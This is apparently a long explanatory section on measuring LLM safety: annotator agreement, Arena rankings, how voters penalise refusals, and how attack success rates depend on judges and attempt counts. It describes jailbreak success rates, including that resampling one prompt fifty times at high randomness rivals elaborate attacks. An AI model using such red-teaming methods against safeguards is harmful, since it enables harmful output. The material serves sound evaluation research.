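Ford and colleagues also report attack success rates, which rose from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 27 per cent for GPT-5. These rates match the share of individual ratings above 1, so a rating of "mildly harmful", which the instructions describe as having minor, negligible impact, counts as a successful attack. The published ratings also allow a stricter count that starts at "moderately harmful".

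| Old and new model | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% to 26.6% | 15.2% to 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% to 19.1% | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62.4% to 54.9% | 53.4% to 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 38.6% to 33.9% | 30.9% to 26.9% |

Under the stricter count, GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o. Its extra successful attacks are all in the mild category, which grew from 4.0 to 13.9 per cent of ratings. The line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful is also where annotators disagreed most often, so it is the result most exposed to a change of panel. Claude's rate rises under both counts, but by 2.5 points under the stricter one instead of 8.5. (The 2026 paper lists Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate as 9 per cent, although its table of ratings and the 2025 paper both give about 11.)

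A change in how the models refused probably contributed to the GPT result. Annotators flagged GPT-4o's responses as outright refusals in 62.8 per cent of ratings, and GPT-5's in 0.4 per cent. When a response wasn't a refusal, annotators found some harm in 52 per cent of ratings for GPT-4o and 27 per cent for GPT-5. The prompts GPT-4o answered may have been unusually effective attacks, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 answers more safely. Still, saying only that GPT became less harmless omits that GPT-5 almost never refused outright and usually gave harmless answers.

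### Why agreement was lowest for the safest model

In the first phase, annotators seemed to agree much less about Claude than about GPT-4o. Van Doren and Ford measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.818 for GPT-4o and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude's responses may have been harder to judge. Alternatively, annotators may have given Claude so many ratings of 1 that little disagreement was expected by chance, in which case even a few disagreements would lower alpha a lot.

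The published ratings allow a rough test of these explanations. If alpha uses squared differences between ratings, multiplying the variance of all the ratings a model received by 1 − α gives the variance among annotators judging the same response.

| Model | Alpha | Variance of all ratings | Variance among annotators on one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 2.17 | 0.45 |
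| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 2.59 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

On this calculation, annotators disagreed about Claude's responses almost exactly as much as about GPT-4o's. Claude's alpha is lower because the ratings of its responses varied less than half as much. Even with identical disagreement, Claude's alpha would have been only about 0.57.

Under other ways of weighting disagreement, harder judgments explain more of the gap between the two models. If ratings are classified only as above 1 or not, Claude's alpha would have been about 0.70 if raters had disagreed equally about both models. Lack of variation then explains about 40 per cent of the gap instead of about 90 per cent, which is still a substantial part.

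Pixtral's responses do seem to have been harder to judge. Its annotators disagreed more than three times as much as Claude's by this measure, even though its alpha is higher. In the 2026 paper, Ford and colleagues add Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that lopsided ratings don't lower. It was 0.964 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.948 for GPT-4o and 0.773 for Pixtral 12B. AC2 can overstate agreement when a model's ratings are nearly all the same, but it supports the view that Pixtral, not Claude, caused the most serious disagreement.

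Van Doren and Ford instead attribute Claude's low alpha to its refusals, because over half of the disagreements about Claude concerned whether a harmless response was a refusal. Annotators gave refusals and other harmless responses the same score of 1, so these disagreements would lower alpha only if the calculation treated refusals as a separate category. Refusals alone can't be the cause, because GPT-4o refused nearly five times as often as Claude and had the highest alpha.

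The method of calculation matters. For the same models in the same phase, the 2026 paper reports an alpha of 0.280 for Claude and 0.936 for GPT-4o. It also reports that annotators agreed exactly on 64 per cent of Claude's ratings. Two people assigning ratings at random in Claude's proportions would agree about 80 per cent of the time on the five-point scale, so the later figures almost certainly count refusals separately. The drop from 0.534 to 0.280 is therefore not a sign of worse annotators. The kappa values from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study need the same caution, because kappa also depends on how often each rating occurs.

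### Random votes and different values

Low agreement alone doesn't show whether a ranking is wrong. The effect depends on why people disagree.

Random votes shrink a gap. Suppose attentive judges prefer model A to model B 80 per cent of the time, a lead of 241 Elo points, but 30 per cent of votes are random because workers are tired or hurried. A wins 80 per cent of the attentive votes and half of the random ones:

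0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

A 71 per cent win rate is a lead of about 156 points. More votes would only estimate the 156 more precisely.

Random votes pull the win rate toward 50 per cent but never past it, so A stays ahead on average however many votes are random. But random votes make A's lead harder to detect. If 30 per cent of votes are random, researchers need about twice as many comparisons to distinguish the lead from zero with the same confidence.

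If the judges in one study share values that the judges in another don't, the two studies can rank the same models in opposite orders. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a response that criticized the Black Lives Matter movement for being too confrontational. One auditor called the response harmful and another called it acceptable. Suppose model P tends to criticize protest movements and model Q tends to praise them. Judges who support the movements might find Q less harmful 80 per cent of the time, while other judges might find P less harmful 70 per cent of the time.

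| Share of judges who support the movements | Q's win rate | Q's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | +108 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 30% | 45% | −35 |

All of these judges could be careful and consistent. Two laboratories with different pools would still publish opposite rankings.

Majority voting, a common remedy for careless labels, can make this problem worse. Suppose 15 per cent of people find a joke offensive because it is about them, and nobody else does. If three randomly chosen people vote, the majority will call the joke harmless about 94 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues kept only test examples on which several people agreed, and they note that they may have missed offense to minority groups as a result. All their annotators were English speakers in the United States.

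Groups can differ in ways that don't affect a ranking. If one group rates every response a point more harmful than another group does, its average harmfulness scores will be higher, but its members may still choose the same response from each pair. A pairwise ranking changes only if the groups disagree about which model's responses are worse.

Detecting group differences also takes many people. Ford and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of age or gender. They estimated that men had 24 per cent lower odds of giving a higher harm rating, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 51 per cent lower to 19 per cent higher. The estimate is imprecise because all 82,256 ratings came from only 29 people. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that gender was the cause, since the men and women on a small panel may also differ in age, politics or experience of the task.

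A cheaper check is to show the same judges some of the same pairs again once they've forgotten their votes. If each judge has a settled view of every pair but votes at random 30 per cent of the time, the two votes will match in about 75 per cent of cases. If judges nearly always repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, and the researchers should report the win rate separately for each group of like-minded judges.

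## Ratings from public votes on Arena

On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The votes express general preference, so an Arena rating isn't a harmlessness score, and a model can even raise its rating by answering a dangerous request that its opponent refuses. But the ratings are calculated with the same mathematics as many harmlessness scores, and Arena had released a log of about 1.8 million votes by August 2024. Researchers have used its data to study how ratings change with the pool of models, the voters and the votes included.

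### How Arena turns votes into ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collects votes. A visitor writes any prompt, reads two answers side by side, and then picks the better one, declares a tie or clicks "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the vote. The researchers asked for comparisons because they thought it would be hard to hold so many people to one grading standard. One visitor may therefore vote for accuracy and another for tone. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 3 per cent of requests as unsafe, so few votes concern harm.

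Arena first used Elo ratings, then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that a win counts twice, while a tie counts as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to half a vote for each side. Arena fixed the scale by setting Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114, so a score of 1,214 is a 100-point lead over Mixtral.

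Huang and colleagues give the conversion to Arena's scale as 400 times the Bradley-Terry score. That factor is correct for scores in base-10 logarithms, but their formula for win probability uses natural logarithms, for which the factor is about 174.

On Arena, Chiang and colleagues favor pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty. To compensate for this uneven sampling, they weight each vote by one divided by the chance of choosing that pair, so that the fitted ratings approximate those from an even mix of pairs. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

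### Why match order changes an Elo rating

The original Elo method updates both models' ratings after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings and A wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The table shows A's final rating lead for two extreme orders of the same results.

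| Order of results | Elo, K = 32 | Elo, K = 1 | Joint Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins 60, then loses 40 | about −400 | +11 | +70 |
| A loses 40, then wins 60 | about +495 | +23 | +70 |

With K at 32, the latest results outweigh the earlier ones. With K at 1, the ratings move so slowly that 100 comparisons aren't enough to reach the 70-point gap that a 60 per cent win rate implies. The joint fit adds up one term per vote, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings, and there is no K to choose.

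Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, so the ratings swing less. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, reshuffled the results and recalculated the ratings with values of K from 1 to 64. When the better model had a 60 per cent chance of winning each comparison, its lead was stable. When the chance was close to 50 per cent, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings made them much more stable.

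But averaging doesn't correct a badly chosen K. In another simulation, A beat B 51 per cent of the time, B beat C 75 per cent of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, B's rating averaged 20 points above A's over 100 orderings. With K at 16, A averaged 7 points above B, the gap implied by a 51 per cent win rate. B had probably gained from its easy wins over C, and with such small updates at K = 1, A had too little time to catch up.

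Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in people's votes on responses to 400 prompts. The order of the votes hardly mattered for two Flan models with a 64–36 split, but it did for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split. Fitting all the votes at once would give the Dolly models the same 7-point gap whatever their order, but with a standard error of about 17 points, that gap would be too small to show that either model was better.

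Many papers use "Elo" for both methods. If a paper used sequential updates, a reader needs to know K and whether the researchers averaged over many orderings of the votes before interpreting a small gap between ratings.

### Preference cycles and missing pairings

Ratings fitted jointly to all the votes still depend on how often each pair of models is compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time. This can happen if voters notice different faults in different pairs. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, all three models get the same rating, because each wins half of its comparisons. If A and C are compared less often than the other pairs, the ratings are no longer equal.

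| Votes on A against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as for the other pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter as many | +35 | 0 | −35 |
| None | +70 | 0 | −70 |

In the last row, the fit predicts that A would beat C 69 per cent of the time, although judges would prefer C 60 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues' weighting would correct the middle row by counting each vote on A against C four times, but it can't correct the last row, which has no votes on that pair. The calculation that Huang and colleagues describe includes the tie weights but doesn't correct for how often each pair met.

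Removing a model can also create a ranking. Removing C from the balanced cycle puts A 70 points ahead of B, even though the votes between A and B are the same as before. Similarly, removing A puts B 70 points ahead of C, and removing B puts C 70 points ahead of A. In a harmlessness study, the researchers' choice of comparison models could therefore determine which of two assistants ranks higher. Readers can check for this only if the paper reports the win rate for each pair.

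The models and prompts on Arena change constantly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts, even if it would have done better or worse on the newer ones.

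To test whether retiring models could affect a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. Most early comparisons used the first task, and most later ones used the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how much it has changed Arena's. Arena has since said that it will mark retired models explicitly.

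### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, Arena introduced an adjusted ranking, called style control, to separate these effects from the rest of an answer's appeal. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)))

The x terms measure how much the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The fit estimates the models' scores together with the β coefficients, which show how much each difference affects votes. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

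Suppose A's answers are twice as long as B's and A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. If, according to the fit, doubling an answer's length alone would produce a 60 per cent win rate, A's adjusted lead is zero. The ordinary score predicts how people would vote on the answers as the models write them, while the adjusted score estimates how they would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

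Style control helps discourage padding, but the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Refusals also tend to be short, so if voters dislike a one-line refusal, style control may attribute some of that dislike to its length and restore part of the model's lost score. Style-controlled and unadjusted scores aren't comparable, even for the same model.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

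Arena lets companies test unreleased models and publishes only the scores of those they release. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta models on the site before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They argue that a company can raise its published score by testing many variants and choosing the best.

Part of the gain from testing several variants is luck. If a company tested 27 identical models and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value. The rest comes from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues simulated both effects, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

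Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone would produce a gain close to this among equally good models, and new votes would remove it, but not the advantage of choosing a variant that voters actually prefer. Arena considers choosing variants this way a proper use of the site, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

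Simon Willison, a technology blogger, objected that Arena's initial reply ignored developers' incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the best score. Arena has a good answer to the claim that the statistical error is large, but not to Willison's objection. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts a published score took. The same problem would arise if a laboratory evaluated 27 versions of an assistant for harmlessness and reported only the best result. Arena later promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release, but only when a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel.

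Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point difference is about one standard error. The experiment is a good reason to distrust differences between close ranks, but it doesn't show that Arena's intervals are too narrow.

Another complaint concerned data, because companies whose models appear more often see more of the public's prompts and can use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google's 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and gave 40.9 per cent instead. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, since Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately,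 at 8.9 per cent. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" compares three versions of one model trained with different shares of Arena data. The version with none beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5 per cent of a set of difficult Arena prompts, and the version with 70 per cent beat it on 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena objected that the result doesn't measure a gain on the live site, because the difficult prompts are a fixed set and an AI judges the answers. The objection is fair, although 7.3 per cent of visitors' prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Developers who train on public red-teaming prompts could similarly improve a harmlessness score without making the model safer on other requests.

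### Two votes that change first place

Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues used a fast approximation to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings exactly. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first.

In both votes, the second-placed model lost to a much weaker opponent, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because they are very unlikely under the fitted ratings, so a careless vote on a mismatched pair can matter more than a considered vote on a close one. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss differs from its expected result by 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

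| Votes | Removals that change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert human judges, was far more robust. Huang and colleagues think the questions and experts may be the reason. Another possible reason is that MT-bench includes only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

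Removing two votes changes first place because the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied, but it barely changes the ratings. The researchers also searched for the most damaging votes to remove, which is a much harsher test than losing a few at random. Still, readers of a harmlessness ranking should look at the gap between ratings and its interval before the rank, especially when a study has only a few thousand votes.

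### Arena in 2026 and its stricter voters

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes Arena as still using blind votes between two anonymous models, and the ratings come from a joint Bradley-Terry fit instead of sequential Elo. But the pool of models, the mix of prompts and the use of style control can differ between scores from different years.

The voters have changed too. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors don't fully explain it. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts didn't remove it either.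 People probably came to expect more as they used better models.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for pairwise ratings, but a change in the share of "both are bad" votes can still affect them, depending on how the fit treats those votes. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of the votes that pick a winner, and all other votes are "both are bad". If the fit counts these as ties, a rise in their share from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent shrinks A's lead from 59 to 54 points. If the fit drops them, the lead stays at 70 points.

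### How voters treat refusals

Safety training affects Arena ratings most directly through refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled responses and used it to find refusals in 49,938 single-prompt Arena comparisons. He separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying the model can't look up today's gold price.

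| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4 per cent of the time, and technical refusals did so 13 per cent of the time. If ties count as half a vote, the overall record of ethical refusals corresponds to a deficit of about 160 Elo points. Leaving out ties doubles the deficit to about 320.

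The classifier was correct on about 88 per cent of the test data, so the exact rates are uncertain. Models that refuse more may also write worse answers in general, but that wouldn't affect a short refusal much. Voters were more tolerant of refusals when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as unsafe, and when the refusal was longer or closer to the subject of the request.

This penalty has little effect on a model's overall rating because ethical refusals made up only 2.7 per cent of responses. If a model began refusing another 3 per cent of prompts, and those refusals did as badly as the average ethical refusal, its rating would fall by about 5 points. Two models with similar Arena ratings could therefore behave very differently when someone asks for help with a crime.

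Refusals affect rankings much more when only risky prompts are counted. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena data to model how people choose among language models. It found that proprietary models gave better responses overall but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. A ranking based only on those requests could favor weaker, more permissive models.

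*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

Asking people about ethics instead of preference may not solve the problem. *Let Them Down Easy!* asked participants in a user study to rate how ethically appropriate a model's response was. How the model responded, from full compliance to direct refusal, explained about 22 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while whether the user's motive was benign or malicious explained 0.04 per cent. Raters in a harmlessness study could likewise reward a response for being helpful when they should be considering what the user might do with it.

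### Ethical refusals under AI judges

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, a difference he calls "moderation bias". He found no such difference for technical refusals, so a general preference for refusals can't explain the result. The earlier finding that an added apology can sway AI judges may be related, but technical refusals often include apologies too.

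Human votes aren't necessarily correct, though the word "bias" suggests they are. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so someone who wanted instructions for a crime has a reason to vote against a refusal. An AI judge has no such stake in the answer, but it may reward a model for refusing to tell a harmless joke. Deciding whether the voter or the AI judge is right about a particular refusal requires separately assessing the request and the harm an answer could do.

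Changing the type of judge can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a cautious model refuses 10 per cent of prompts on ethical grounds, and a permissive model answers them all. The two are evenly matched on the other 90 per cent. Human voters give the refusals a 10 per cent win rate, so the cautious model wins 46 per cent overall, counting ties as half a win, and trails by 28 rating points. An AI judge gives the same refusals a 60 per cent win rate, which puts the cautious model 7 rating points ahead. A developer who used human voters in one paper and an AI judge in the next could report that the cautious model had overtaken its rival, even if neither model's responses had changed.

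## Attack success rates compared across studies

Many safety evaluations report an attack success rate instead of comparing responses in pairs. This rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful. It has a natural zero, since a model with a rate of 0 per cent gave no response that the judge considered harmful. This makes rates easier to compare across studies than Elo scores in some respects. But two studies can test the same model and report very different rates if they counted different events or their judges made different mistakes.

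### What the natural zero solves

An attack success rate, unlike an Elo score, doesn't depend on which other models are in the study or require a reference model set to zero. If the Elo gap between two models is near zero, they may both refuse every harmful request or both comply with every one. Their attack success rates would be 0 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

Attack success rates depend on the mix of prompts, as pairwise scores do, and even more on where the judge draws the line between harmful and harmless. In Ford and colleagues' ratings, GPT-5 had a higher rate than GPT-4o if mild harm counted as a success, and a lower rate if it didn't. A rate also doesn't measure severity, so half a plan for a bank robbery counts the same as a complete one.

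### When two rates estimate the same thing

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the rate researchers observe from the probability they want to know. They argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each observed rate is a good estimate of its probability.

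Their analogy is a medical trial. Comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the standard treatment's three-year rate would be conceptually incoherent, even with perfect records and thousands of patients. If both rates covered three years but one hospital had recorded some deaths as survivals, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement would be invalid.

To say exactly which probability a rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to specify three components:

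- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful.
- The distribution of harmful requests defines which requests the study is about and how common each kind is.
- The conditions define what the person attacking the model knows, has access to and may do.

Researchers must also say how they combine several attempts at one request into a single result. The judge only approximates the success criterion, and the test prompts are only a sample of the harmful requests, so either can make a measurement invalid.

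The prompts used to test a model may not be harmful. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and reported that models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them on the first attempt. In some categories the figure was 80 per cent or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that refused all ten would have a lower attack success rate than one that answered them, without being much safer.

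Comparing categories within one study has a similar problem. If a model's attack success rate is 60 per cent for adult content and 20 per cent for crime, the model may have stronger safeguards for crime, or the researchers may have written crime prompts that were less likely to succeed against any model. The comparison would be sound if the prompts in both categories were a representative sample of what people ask.

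Two studies can be comparable even if their procedures differ. To compare toxic language in English and French, researchers would need different prompts and probably different judges, but the same definition of toxicity. Identical procedures can still give a misleading comparison, because if a developer trains a new model on the test prompts, repeating the test will make the model look safer than it is.

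### One attempt or many

An attack success rate sounds like a share of attempts, but it is usually a share of requests. Researchers may try each request many times and count it as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Two studies could report very different attack success rates for the same model, even with the same requests and a perfect judge, if they allow different numbers of attempts per request. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, and an attack counts as successful if any attempt works. The expected rate would be 5 per cent with one attempt, 64 per cent with 20 and 92 per cent with 50.

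Some published comparisons have mixed success rates over many attempts with success rates from a single attempt. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method produced 392 responses to each request, while the established method was scored on one. Even if each response had only a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

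To see how much repetition contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 100 requests under 49 sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and collected 49 responses per request at each setting. For the larger of the two Llama 2 chat models they tested, the chance of success on a single response stayed near 20 per cent under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

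The single-response rate can stay the same while the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that under one setting a model always gives a harmful response to 20 of the 100 requests and never to the other 80. Both rates are 20 per cent. Under a more random setting, each request has a 20 per cent chance of getting a harmful response on each attempt. The single-response rate is still 20 per cent, but almost every request now succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. The real change was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

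Sending the same prompt repeatedly can work about as well as an elaborate attack method. The researchers sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' study to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, unaltered, 50 times each under a highly random setting. They counted at least one success for 83 per cent of the prompts. In the original study, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 per cent on this model, and most of the others were below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent success could have come from the number of attempts.

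A single-response rate suits questions about people who ask once, and an any-of-20 rate suits those about people who keep trying. Readers can't convert one rate into the other without results for each request. If attempts are independent and the single-response rate is 5 per cent, the any-of-20 rate could be anywhere from 5 to 64 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the model always failed on the same 5 per cent of requests and never on the rest, and 64 per cent if every request carried the same risk.

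### Judges that err differently on different models

Suppose models A and B both truly give harmful responses to 10 per cent of requests, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful responses from each. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of A's harmless responses and 10 per cent of B's, perhaps because B likes to discuss a dangerous subject before declining to help. The observed rate is

catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

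The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 10.8 per cent, for A and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, for B. B looks far more dangerous although the two models are equally safe. If B's true rate were only 5 per cent, its observed rate would be 14 per cent, and B would still score worse than A despite being safer.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80 per cent accurate on each of two models that both fail half the time, yet it measures failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent. It misses more failures in the first model and raises more false alarms about the second.

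Real judges treat models differently. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64 and 36 per cent, reversing their order.

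*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, one widely used classifier correctly classified 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58 per cent of a larger Gemma model's. The classifier is probably more accurate in ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another judge had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Even so, its accuracy differed between the two models, so a judge's errors may not cancel out when models are compared.

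If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For A, this is (0.108 − 0.02) / 0.88, and for B it is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80. Both equal 10 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

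The correction needs human labels for each model. Applying A's error rates to B would give B a corrected rate of 18.2 per cent, leaving the false difference in place. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on AI-graded exam answers. On biology questions, one judge was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one when grading a Qwen model, but only 9 points more likely when grading a Gemma model. Using shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The case study did not involve safety, but the same arithmetic applies to failure rates.

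*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms matter most when true failures are rare. If a model fails once in a thousand responses, a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless responses would report a failure rate of about 2.1 per cent. About 96 per cent of the responses it flagged would be harmless.

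Some current judges make far more errors than this. The judges behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared safety test, are reported to miss 16.4 per cent of harmful responses and flag 37.9 per cent of safe ones. With those error rates, a model that truly failed 10 per cent of the time would appear to fail about 42 per cent of the time. The benchmark's report warns against reading its rates as precise estimates.

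### The same requests under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects scores within one benchmark. The study tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. A Qwen3 model used a written rubric to judge whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

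Here are the results for three of the methods, averaged over the models.

| Attack method | Keyword check | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Method A ranks first of the eight methods under the keyword check and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 responses from one model that the classifier's selection step had picked for this method, and found that 31 merely restated the request. Such responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm. The classifier found no successes for method B, so it isn't simply more lenient than the rubric.

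Averaging each model's published rates over all eight methods gives a more reassuring result.

| Model | Keyword check | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but comparing rates across judges could still badly mislead a reader. If one paper had tested Llama 2 with the keyword check and another had tested Qwen3 with the rubric, Llama 2 would appear to fail about twice as often, even though its attack success rate was lower than Qwen3's under every judge.

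The number of attempts also changed how two methods ranked. On Vicuna, method B scored 32 per cent with one response per request, while another method scored 64 per cent with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses, method B scored 66 per cent and the other method scored 16 per cent. They had also reduced the number of separate searches the other method ran, so the limit on responses may not fully explain the reversal.

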